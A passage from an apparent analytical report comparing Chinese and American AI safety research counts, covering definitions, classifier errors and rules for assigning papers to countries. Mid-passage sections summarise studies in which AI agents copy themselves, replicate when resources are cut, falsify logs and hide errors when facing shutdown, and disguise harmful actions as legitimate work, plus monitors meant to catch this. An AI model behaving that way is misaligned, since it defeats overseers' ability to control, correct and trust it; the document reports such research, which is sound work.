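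The kinds of institution have changed less. Most of the 11 groups in the 2024 report were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, and universities account for 20 of the 28 groups in 2026, according to EconoTimes. Companies have become more active, and the number of private laboratories among the key groups rose from two in May 2024 to five at the end of that year. Shanghai AI Laboratory stands out among the non-university institutions because its researchers co-authored about one in ten papers.

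### Strengths and limits of the list

The list is more current than a large database. Concordia AI published a figure for April 2026 that July, while ETO warns that its two most recent years may be incomplete. Readers can also look up the individual papers to see whether a group works on jailbreaks or self-replication, whereas ETO's classifier labels both as safety research.

Nobody has compiled an American or European list by the same rules, so 57 Chinese papers in a month could be many or few by international standards.

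Compiling the list also takes judgement. Careful readers might disagree about whether a paper on training a chatbot to follow instructions more closely is alignment research or ordinary product development, and about what makes a Chinese contribution substantial. For example, *The State of AI Safety in China* lists ByteDance's Responsible AI team as a key Chinese group, although the company's researchers in the United States did the relevant work. Changes in how thoroughly the staff search could also affect the trend.

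Concordia AI promotes AI safety and works with some of the institutions whose papers it counts. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its technical staff contributed to the accompanying report on risky models. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, paid it for a safety assessment in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. These terms protect that assessment's findings, but Concordia AI still has reasons to maintain good relations with Chinese laboratories and to present the field as active.

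This interest is more likely to make the staff select papers generously than list false information, because anyone can check the papers in the database. Generous selection would inflate the totals, but it would distort the growth rate only if the staff became more generous over time. An independent count would help to test this. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces an American nonprofit's fortnightly bulletin, which also follows Chinese safety papers but is a news service and does not try to count them all.

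### Self-replication

A model self-replicates if it copies its own files and starts a second working version without human help. This ability matters for loss of control because people could no longer stop the model by shutting down one computer.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could copy themselves. Agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials, and agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The researchers said this crossed a red line, but the task was much easier than a real escape. They had told the agents to replicate and had given them tools for running commands. The model files were already on the computer, and the copies stayed there. To escape from a company, a model would need access to its own protected files and another machine powerful enough to run them. The experiment shows that the models had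 the technical skill to copy themselves, but not that they would try to or could get past security.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study from Shanghai AI Laboratory summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*, tested whether models would try to replicate themselves in two situations where replication might seem useful. In one, an agent monitors a computer system during a sudden rise in load. In the other, somebody reduces the resources the agent runs on. The researchers divided replication into four stages: the agent recognises that something needs to be done, forms the intention to replicate, creates a copy, and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

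Replicating in response to a loss of resources is more worrying than replicating under heavy load, because it looks more like self-preservation. Engineers routinely start additional copies of a program when traffic rises, so an agent that does the same may just be imitating normal practice, although it should ask for permission first. Reporting a single result for both situations could make the models seem more dangerous than they are.

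### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessments

The same laboratory has tested models for a much wider range of dangers. Its framework with Concordia AI covers seven: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that developers should never cross. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine monitoring is enough. If a model is between the lines, developers should add protections and restrict its release. If it is above the red line, they should suspend development or release.

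The laboratory published the framework in July 2025 with a technical report on tests of 18 leading models, according to Concordia AI. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. Within a few months, the laboratory also found that more than half of the models tested in a simulated workplace tended to self-replicate. The two findings are compatible because this tendency is a warning sign, while a red line marks a danger that nobody should tolerate. Headline results like these depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold.

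AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judges that Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations build on the best international practice. The approach resembles the safety frameworks of Western developers, but the laboratory tests other developers' models, and those developers have no obligation to act on its findings.

### Deception and other misbehaviour by agents

Chinese researchers were already testing models for worrying tendencies in early 2024. OpenEval, a set of tests from Tianjin University, includes questions on power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems. Such tests mostly examine a model's answers, while in more recent studies researchers give an agent a task and observe what it does.

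*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes several such studies from early 2026. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile gave agents tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. The researchers identified two main triggers. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors, and agents that served a particular person or organisation bent the rules in its favour. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, but it shifted it from deceiving people towards breaking rules openly and justifying doing so.

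The 65% figure is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers designed every task to create a conflict in which an agent that refused would fail. The finding on reasoning is more informative because it comes from comparing models under the same conditions. It suggests that this problem will not disappear as models get smarter.

A Fudan team around Yang Min, a dean at the university, built AutoControl Arena, a system for testing AI agents. Realistic test environments take a long time to build by hand. A language model can simulate one quickly but may lose track of details, such as which files an agent has deleted. AutoControl Arena therefore runs files, databases and tools as real program code and uses a language model only for dialogue and other flexible content. If an agent deletes a file, the code removes it, and the language model can generate a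 colleague's angry e-mail about it. In the team's tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise harmful actions as legitimate work.

If capable agents hide what they do, developers need better ways to monitor them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG is a set of monitoring models that flag unsafe behaviour and explain where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. The laboratory released it with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people had checked. AIR, from Tianjin University, detects an incident after it happens, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repetition. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each step its developers measured. Neither result shows how well the tools would work against an agent that tries to avoid detection.

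### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Chinese work on biological misuse includes research on protein models, which generate the sequences or structures of proteins. These models could help design medicines, but also toxins. *SafeProtein*, by researchers at three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton, tests them with 429 toxic and viral proteins. Attacks meant to make a model reproduce such a protein succeeded up to 70% of the time, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

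That is a serious weakness in the models' filters, but it is far from a usable weapon. The researchers tested with proteins already known to be harmful, and reproducing a known toxin on a computer helps an attacker less than inventing a new one. The attacker would also have to make the protein in a laboratory. A separate paper from Zhejiang University proposes a defence. It links harmful and safe proteins in a large database by their biological properties, then uses the database to train models to avoid the harmful ones. In tests, the models became safer and remained useful.

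Research on chemical misuse began earlier. By spring 2024, Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China had built a benchmark for AI misuse in science, focused on chemistry. Concordia AI highlighted three more papers on the dangers of AI in science that year, all international collaborations.

Much of the testing for cyber misuse happens outside universities. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked adequate protection against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape human control, but rates this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has invited companies to register for its first safety assessments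 of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such assessments do not always produce research papers, so a list of papers understates how much testing China does.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI also runs its own tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives Chinese and foreign models a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the GPT and Claude models had consistently low indices even though they are among the most capable. The index must therefore give considerable weight to a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

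Over the year before that report, the highest index any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. This record can never fall, and a single badly protected model can raise it. Results for individual developers were more mixed. The indices of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then declined in some areas, including cyberattacks.

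In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. That fits the Chinese studies of agents, in which better reasoning did not make models behave better. Training a model to refuse questions about poisons is easier than training it to stay honest whenever dishonesty would help it finish a task.

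In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models have become much more capable since 2025, so a large increase is plausible. But earlier increases were at most 50% in a year, and this one coincided with the new version. If that version uses harder tests or a different formula, part of the increase comes from the change in measurement.

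### How much of the growth is new interest?

The number of safety papers can grow for two reasons:

growth in safety papers = growth in all papers on large models × growth in safety's share of those papers

Concordia AI's count grew about eightfold between 2023 and April 2026. The list contains only safety papers, so it cannot show whether safety's share of Chinese research on large models also grew. If that research as a whole grew eightfold over the same period, safety's share did not change, and Chinese researchers were no more interested in safety than before.

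In ETO's figures for 2019–2024, Chinese AI research and safety's share of it both roughly doubled, so they contributed about equally to the growth in safety research. Overall growth in research was probably more important for Concordia AI's list, because research on large language models has grown much faster than AI research in general since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Counting only papers on large models adds to the apparent growth. Many researchers who had studied the safety of smaller models switched to large ones after 2022, so their papers began to count even though their interests had not changed. For instance, one Tsinghua group tested whether altered images could mislead GPT-4V and Google's Bard, two chatbots that accept pictures, but researchers had been attacking image classifiers in this way for years.

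Some evidence also points to new interest in safety. The increase in company laboratories among the key groups suggests that more organisations have made safety a regular part of their research. The studies of self-replication and concealment are better evidence, because small image classifiers cannot copy themselves or falsify a log, so these studies do more than apply older research to a new kind of model. However, most of the papers on the list in 2023 and 2024 were on alignment and robustness, and much of that work also helps companies build better products.

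The general growth of language-model research probably explains more than half of the increase since 2023. Growing interest in safety explains a smaller part, most visibly in research on agents, which expanded rapidly in 2025 and 2026.

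## How the definition of safety research changes the comparison

Chinese and American researchers favour different topics, so changing the definition of safety research can raise one country's paper count more than the other's. For example, a Chinese university's paper on helping a small image classifier cope with blurred photographs would count as safety research under ETO's definition but not under Concordia AI's, because the model is too small. An American university's paper on racial bias in hiring software would fit the definitions of ETO and Stanford HAI, but the 2026 tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS puts such work under ethics.

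### Four definitions side by side

ETO deliberately defined AI safety broadly, to cover most of what people mean by the term. The definition includes robustness, alignment, explainability, unwanted bias, tests of AI systems in real use, and the training of users. It excludes most research on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and AI tools for safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. A paper is also less likely to qualify if its main evidence is a better benchmark score. This could lower the count for a country whose researchers tend to present robustness work as benchmark gains.

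Stanford HAI's definition includes privacy. Its keywords also include "fraud detection" and "threat detection", which often refer to using AI against criminals, the kind of work that ETO leaves out. The language-model check may remove some of the papers that match these keywords.

The conference tracker classifies papers with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of keywords. The model puts each paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scores how central safety is to the paper.

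| | ETO | Stanford HAI | Concordia AI | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | yes | only if a listed word appears | yes | yes |
| Bias and fairness | yes | yes | no category of its own | no |
| Explaining models | yes | yes | interpretability | interpretability |
| Privacy | mostly no | yes | no category of its own | no category of its own |
| Small models | yes | yes | no | some |
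| Who or what decides | trained classifier | keywords, then people or a language model | staff | language model |

### How ETO built its classifier

The hand-labelled sample behind ETO's classifier contained 2,806 articles that might be about safety. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and their labels matched the originals 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Even informed readers often disagreed about what counts as safety research.

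ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling rules. Sixty-nine of the rules were based on words in the title, abstract or venue, or on a range of publication years. For example, a rule might label an article as safety research if its title contains "adversarial example". The other 14 rules were based on groups of similarly worded articles. On average, about five rules applied to each article, and they conflicted for about a tenth of the articles.

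The classifier learned from labels that these rules produced, so it can repeat their mistakes. If the rules favour recent articles, for example, the classifier will exaggerate growth, which would help countries that published much of their AI research recently, including China, in the comparison.

Errors can also distort the comparison when they have nothing to do with dates. Suppose countries A and B each publish 300 true safety papers, A among 10,000 AI papers and B among 30,000. A classifier finds 80% of the true safety papers and wrongly includes 1% of the others:

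Country A: 0.80 × 300 + 0.01 × 9,700 = 240 + 97 = 337

Country B: 0.80 × 300 + 0.01 × 29,700 = 240 + 297 = 537

Country B seems to produce 59% more safety research than A, although the true amounts are equal.

China is in the position of country B, because it has nearly 1.8 times as many AI articles as the United States in ETO's database. In ETO's test, about 27% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research were not safety research. If the same is true of the whole database and the mistakes are spread evenly across all non-safety AI articles, the classifier wrongly includes about 0.84% of them. Roughly 3,800 of China's 6,772 safety articles would then be mistakes, compared with 2,100 of the 11,829 American ones. Removing these mistakes and adding an estimate of the safety articles that the classifier missed would give totals of about 3,700 for China and 12,200 for the United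 States, an American lead of 3.3 to one instead of 1.75 to one.

The real distortion is probably smaller than this calculation suggests. A classifier is more likely to confuse safety with a related topic, such as accuracy on noisy images, than with crop forecasting. Countries with more safety research probably also publish more on these related topics, which would spread the mistakes more evenly between China and the United States. ETO also tested the classifier on articles that staff had picked as possibly relevant, so its error rate on the whole database could differ. Still, the calculation shows that the size of the American lead depends heavily on an error rate that ETO has measured only on a small sample.

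### Flat or rising at the same conferences

The tracker and Stanford HAI both cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but report very different trends. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI has made up about 8% of accepted papers at these conferences and AAAI since 2019. In the tracker, the share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

| Year | Safety papers in the tracker | Share of accepted papers in the tracker | Responsible AI papers, Stanford HAI |
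|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 644 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,521 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | not given |

The tracker's 2026 figures do not include NeurIPS, and Stanford HAI's totals also include AAAI, AIES and FAccT.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of topics. Fairness, privacy and explainability were already established subjects in 2019, and the tracker puts most papers on them in other classes. But Stanford HAI found 162 papers on security and safety alone that year, while the tracker found nine safety papers at half as many conferences. Many of the 162 were probably about attacks on image classifiers, which the tracker's language model seems to have mostly classed as reliability or general capabilities. If researchers now use the word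 "safety" more often for similar work, part of the tracker's increase reflects a change in wording.

Keyword searches have the opposite weakness. They can become outdated as a field changes, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. Stanford HAI's lists include neither "jailbreak" nor "alignment", so the search probably misses more of the recent work on chatbots than of the older work on classifiers. This would help keep the share it measures flat.

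By 2025 the two counts were similar in size. Applying Stanford HAI's percentages to the numbers of accepted papers in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of ten AI conferences, gives about 960 responsible AI papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, compared with 744 safety papers in the tracker. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, since privacy papers count toward the responsible AI total and alignment papers may count only toward the tracker's.

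The tracker's results do not include country totals, but its definition would probably favor China in a comparison over several years. Of the tracker's safety papers from 2019 to 2025, 84% date from the last two years, compared with 47% of Stanford HAI's responsible AI papers. The tracker's total therefore depends much more on recent research, where China is strongest.

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on deception, dangerous capabilities and monitoring grew from almost nothing.

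Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations. The tracker's makers searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. An analyst who defined safety research by its best-known organisations would therefore miss most of it, probably including much of the work at Chinese universities.

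### Which topics favour which country

Counting bias research as safety research strongly favours the United States. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias from several large databases and the FAccT conference. American institutions contributed to 389 of them, British institutions to 79, and Chinese and German institutions to 60 each. The ratio of American to Chinese papers is about 6.5 to one, nearly four times the ratio in ETO's safety figures.

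China's share of bias research varies by topic. It is 1.5% for general methods of measuring and reducing bias, 4% for bias in medical AI, and about 19% for bias in language models and in recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. A definition of safety research that includes bias only in language models would therefore lower China's share much less than one that includes all fairness research.

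ETO does not say how many of its safety articles are about bias, so the effect of excluding them is unknown. If, for example, 2,000 of the American articles were about bias and the 6.5:1 ratio held, China would have about 310. Excluding bias articles from both countries' totals would then shrink the American lead from 1.75:1 to about 1.5:1.

Including fairness probably also lowers China's share in Stanford HAI's count, where fairness was the second-largest topic in 2025, so China's reported lead that year came despite it. Privacy cannot explain the lead either. Even if all 248 privacy papers were Chinese and none had an American co-author, removing them would leave China with 564 papers, against 394 for the United States.

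Counting robustness as safety research probably favours China, although the evidence is indirect. In Toner and Acharya's research clusters, China trailed the United States in robustness but was growing fast, while in interpretability it was far behind. ETO's definition also includes work on noisy or corrupted data, which covers many experiments with images, so China's strength in computer vision probably raises its count. Concordia AI's rule against small models would exclude much of this research, so an American list with the same rule might put China further behind than ETO's count does.

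### Where safety ends and ethics begins

The disagreement over bias is part of a larger one about whether AI ethics research counts as safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Excluding the ethics-only papers would remove nearly half of the total.

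The two groups of researchers seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. This rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, which suggests that a fairly small number of people connect the two groups. However, 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists, so the groups are less separate than the collaboration figures suggest.

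*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how far each discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. The ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT, and the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 as serious attempts to connect the two fields.

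The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on a new way to detect jailbreaks has little reason to discuss ethics research. Researchers in both fields study how to make AI systems more transparent, and worry that results are hard to reproduce and that governance is inadequate. A strict boundary between the fields would separate research on the same problem based on terminology.

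### Broad or narrow?

The main argument for a broad definition is that it serves people with different concerns. But ETO accepts that a reader who cares mainly about long-term dangers may be looking at figures for a different body of research. Some ethics researchers give a further reason to include bias, which is that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

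One argument for a narrower definition is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. This is a reason to exclude some ethics papers from a count of technical research, but a weak reason to exclude papers on bias. Many of those propose an algorithm and test how well it works, which makes them as technical as a paper on robustness.

A broad count is a poor measure of how much China does to prevent catastrophic accidents, because a country could rank high by publishing thousands of papers on noisy images and almost nothing on deceptive models. A narrow count measures this more directly but includes very few papers. The tracker found 34 papers on scheming and deception and three on biological risk at the conferences it covers since 2019, so one productive laboratory could determine which country leads.

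A narrower topic also makes classifier errors more damaging. Suppose countries A and B each publish only 30 true papers on the topic, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The classifier would count about 124 papers for A and 324 for B, so B would seem to have 2.6 times as much research, compared with 1.6 times for the broader topic. A narrow count therefore needs a much more accurate classifier, or people who check the papers.

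The best solution is a broad count with separate figures for each topic and country, so that readers can add up the topics they consider relevant. None of the four counts offers this. The tracker comes closest, because its makers publish each safety paper's topic and the language model's reason for including it, but someone would still have to add the authors' countries.

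## How a paper is assigned to China

The same paper can be classified as Chinese under one rule and American under another. Most counts of safety research go by the authors' affiliations, but analysts still have to decide how to divide a joint paper between countries and where to place cases such as a Beijing laboratory owned by an American company.

### One paper under seven rules

Suppose six researchers write a paper on jailbreaks. Three are at Tsinghua, two are at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and one is at a university in Singapore. The first author is a Tsinghua student and the last author is a Carnegie Mellon professor. The three Tsinghua authors and one of the Carnegie Mellon authors earned their first degrees in China. The other two earned theirs in the countries where they work.

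| Rule | China | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any author at an organisation in the country (whole counting) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last author | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional, by authors | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Fractional, by organisations | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Headquarters of each author's employer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Place of each author's first degree | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

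Whole counting counts a paper with three authors from China and one from Singapore once for each country. A paper can also be assigned by its first author, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work, or by its last author, who has usually supervised it. Neither of these two rules works when a paper lists its authors alphabetically, as some theory papers do.

Fractional counting has two common versions. The Nature Index, a database of papers in selected science journals, divides each paper among its authors on the assumption that they contributed equally. The dataset behind Our World in Data's *Scientific and technical journal articles* (2025) divides each paper among the participating organisations, so three authors from Tsinghua add no more to China's count than one would.

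The headquarters rule gives the same result here as fractional counting by authors, because all six authors work in their university's home country. If one of the Tsinghua authors worked for Microsoft in Beijing, China's share under the headquarters rule would fall to 0.33 and the American share would rise to 0.50.

### A hundred papers

Now take 100 papers, of which 50 have only American authors, 30 have only Chinese authors and 20 are joint.

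| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 70 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Joint papers split equally | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| First author, if Americans lead every joint paper | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| First author, if Chinese researchers lead every joint paper | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |

Splitting the joint papers subtracts ten from each country's count, so the gap stays at 20 papers while the ratio grows. With only two countries, switching from whole counting to equal splitting can never change which one is ahead. Even if 2,000 of the safety articles in ETO's database were joint US–Chinese papers, splitting them would raise the American lead only from 1.75:1 to about 1.9:1. Splitting would also increase China's proportional lead in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025.

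How organisations are credited can distort the comparison more. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported an analysis by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy of more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR in 2026. When he gave every institution full credit for each paper it took part in, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%. Dividing the credit for each paper among its institutions instead gave China 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

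Under the full-credit method, a paper by three Chinese universities counts three times for China. If Chinese papers involve more institutions than American ones, this inflates China's share. The two results also cover different sets of institutions, because the 44% and 32% apply only to the top 50. American research could be spread across more small institutions outside that group.

The near-tie also has a weakness, because it leaves almost 44% of the credit for the rest of the world, while only about a quarter of the authors at NeurIPS in 2025 worked outside China and the United States. Some of that credit may belong to institutions that the analysis could not match to a country. *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), from AI World, a data project affiliated with a European think tank, uses author affiliations instead. Chinese institutions account for about 40% of the affiliations on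 poster papers, which are the large majority of papers, and American institutions for about 30%. China was therefore probably ahead at ICLR, but by less than the viral 44% figure suggests.

### Company laboratories abroad

Microsoft Research Asia is based in Beijing. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by the think tank MacroPolo, counts the laboratory's researchers as American because Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States. Yamauchi and Katsurai count the laboratory as Chinese because of its location.

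This one decision reverses their ranking of companies by joint papers with universities, in which Microsoft Research Asia came first with 612. The top ten contains six entries they class as Chinese, with 1,522 papers, and four American ones, with 583. Under the headquarters rule, the American companies would lead by 1,195 to 910. (A paper with two companies counts twice in these sums.)

ByteDance's Responsible AI team is the opposite case, because it belongs to a Chinese company but did its safety research in the United States. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists both this team and Microsoft's laboratory among its key Chinese groups. A strict location rule would exclude ByteDance's team, and a strict headquarters rule would exclude Microsoft's laboratory. By including both, Concordia AI treats Chinese research more broadly than either rule would.

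Large databases handle such cases automatically and often inconsistently. If the public register that ETO relies on has a single entry for a company, ETO assigns staff at all the company's offices to the same country. But "Google UK" may also appear in the corpus as a separate organisation, so a company's foreign offices can be assigned to the headquarters country in some papers and to the country where they are located in others.

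### Two affiliations, and Hong Kong

Some researchers list two employers, such as a university at home and another where they hold a visiting post. ETO records both, so a paper by a single author with posts at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon counts once for each country and looks like an international collaboration. Fractional counting needs a rule for splitting such an author's credit, usually half to each employer. If one of the Carnegie Mellon authors in the six-author example also listed Tsinghua, China's share by authors would rise from 0.50 to 0.58.

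Hong Kong is part of China but has its own research funding and visa rules, and analysts disagree about whether to count it separately. MacroPolo counts its institutions as Chinese, while Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately. In the ICLR analysis, Hong Kong accounted for 7.7% of the top 50 institutions' total, so including it would raise China's share from 44% to more than half.

Counting Hong Kong as part of China could even change which country ranks first. In March 2026, The Economist counted the papers at NeurIPS 2025 by the location of the lead author and found 2,152 from China and 1,810 from the United States. Its chart has no entry for Hong Kong, so the Chinese figure probably includes it. China's lead was 342 papers, about 6% of all those counted. If that many had lead authors in Hong Kong, mainland China and the United States were tied.

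### Where researchers of Chinese origin work

Many authors at American institutions grew up in China. Analysts seldom know an author's nationality, so they use the country of the first degree instead, which misclassifies some people. MacroPolo, for example, counted Chinese-born researchers who went to college in the United States as American unless it could find out where they went to high school.

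The longest series of such data covers authors at NeurIPS. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reuses a sample of 675 authors for its 2019 figures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) has the newest figures, which cover more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US | Share of Chinese-origin authors working in China |
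|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

The 2022 row uses the Carnegie Endowment's figures. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share that year at 42%, which would make the later decline somewhat smaller.

China's lead over the United States in 2025 was about 1.2 to one by place of work. It was more than four to one by place of first degree, because only 13% of authors had an American first degree. The difference comes from the roughly 18% of all authors who had a first degree from China and worked elsewhere, most of them probably in the United States. For every author of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

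American research depends heavily on people from China. In 2019, 27% of authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. The news site KrASIA, citing the original series, gives 38% for 2022. Estimates for 2025 differ. The Economist found roughly 35% in a sample of almost 4,000 authors, while the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four percentage points since 2022.

Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of the 100 Chinese-origin authors who worked there in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten were in China and three were in other countries. China's gain came mainly from younger researchers who never left, although returns have also become more common. According to The Economist, 12% of the Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back to China in 2019, and 28% had by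 2025. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 people who wrote the AI developer DeepSeek's main papers have never had an affiliation outside China.

These studies cover AI research as a whole. The proportions could differ among safety researchers, for instance if American safety organisations recruit fewer people from China than American computer science departments do.

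### Missing affiliations

A rule based on affiliation can't assign a paper to a country when the data do not show where its authors work. ETO's corpus covers every field of research and has no author data for 21% of its articles. Some of the remaining articles list authors without their employers. ETO does not publish separate figures on missing data for AI safety or for individual countries.

Conference papers usually list affiliations on the first page, but software cannot always turn these into usable data. The affiliation texts that Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted from PDFs often ran a department, a university and a street address together, and 12% of the distinct texts had no close match in the register of research organisations. The share of papers affected was probably smaller, because an unusual spelling may appear on only one paper, while the name of a large university appears on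 hundreds.

Analysts can fill most of these gaps if the collection is small enough. Only two of the about 5,760 NeurIPS papers in The Economist's chart appear to lack a country. Automatic services are less complete. Paper Copilot, a conference statistics website, warns that papers with missing or ambiguous affiliations may have no country in its charts.

The counts probably miss more Chinese research than American research. The usual databases cover AAAI and IJCAI poorly, and Chinese institutions are prominent at both. Delays in recording affiliations also affect China more, because more of its safety research is recent.

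If ETO's count missed 20% of American safety articles and 40% of Chinese ones, the true American lead for 2019–2024 would be about 1.3:1 instead of 1.75:1. With the same 20% of American articles missed, China would have been ahead only if the count missed more than 54% of Chinese articles. Missing affiliations could therefore exaggerate the American lead considerably, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

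### Choosing a rule

Fractional counting by author, based on where each author works, is the best choice for measuring national capacity, meaning how much research a country's institutions can do. It gives China half the credit for the six-author paper, which is closer to China's contribution than the full credit it gets under whole counting. *Publications Output*, from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science, reports both fractional and whole counts, so readers can see how much the choice matters. None of the main counts of safety papers reports both.

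A regulator who wants to know where the work happens should also use the author's workplace, because local law applies there. Under this rule, Microsoft Research Asia counts as Chinese and ByteDance's American team as American. The headquarters rule is better for studying who controls the research, because the parent company can decide which projects to fund and whether to publish results.

Assigning papers by place of first degree suits questions about a community of people. Someone planning a safety workshop in Chinese, or estimating how many researchers might move back to China, would want to include graduates of Chinese universities who are now at American ones. The same rule would be misleading in a comparison of national output, because it credits China with research that American institutions funded and supervised.

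ETO's figures use whole counting, which assigns a paper to a country if any of its authors worked at an institution there, even if only one author out of ten did. The figures therefore measure only how many papers a country's institutions took part in.

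## What English-language databases and arXiv leave out

Most counts of papers by country rely on databases that hold little of what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, which lowers China's total. These databases also lack much of what American and British laboratories publish on their own websites, which lowers the Western total. More Chinese papers are probably missing, but the missing Western work includes more research on the most capable models.

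### Chinese journals

Readers usually find Chinese-language research through China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. *China Research Spotlight*, a brochure from CNKI's American distributor, East View, reports that CNKI holds nearly 167,000 journal articles and 27,000 theses on AI. Across the natural sciences, Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a selective international database.

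*Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAlex, one of the sources of ETO's corpus, with the database of Wanfang Data, a Chinese company where one of the researchers works. The comparison uses the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core journals. OpenAlex covered 734 of them, or 37%, and held only 24% of the articles in those 734. In industrial technology, the class that includes computing, it covered 34% of the journals and held 27% of the articles in the journals it covered. If the missing journals publish about as many articles each as the covered ones, OpenAlex has roughly 9% of the core-journal articles in this class (0.34 × 0.27).

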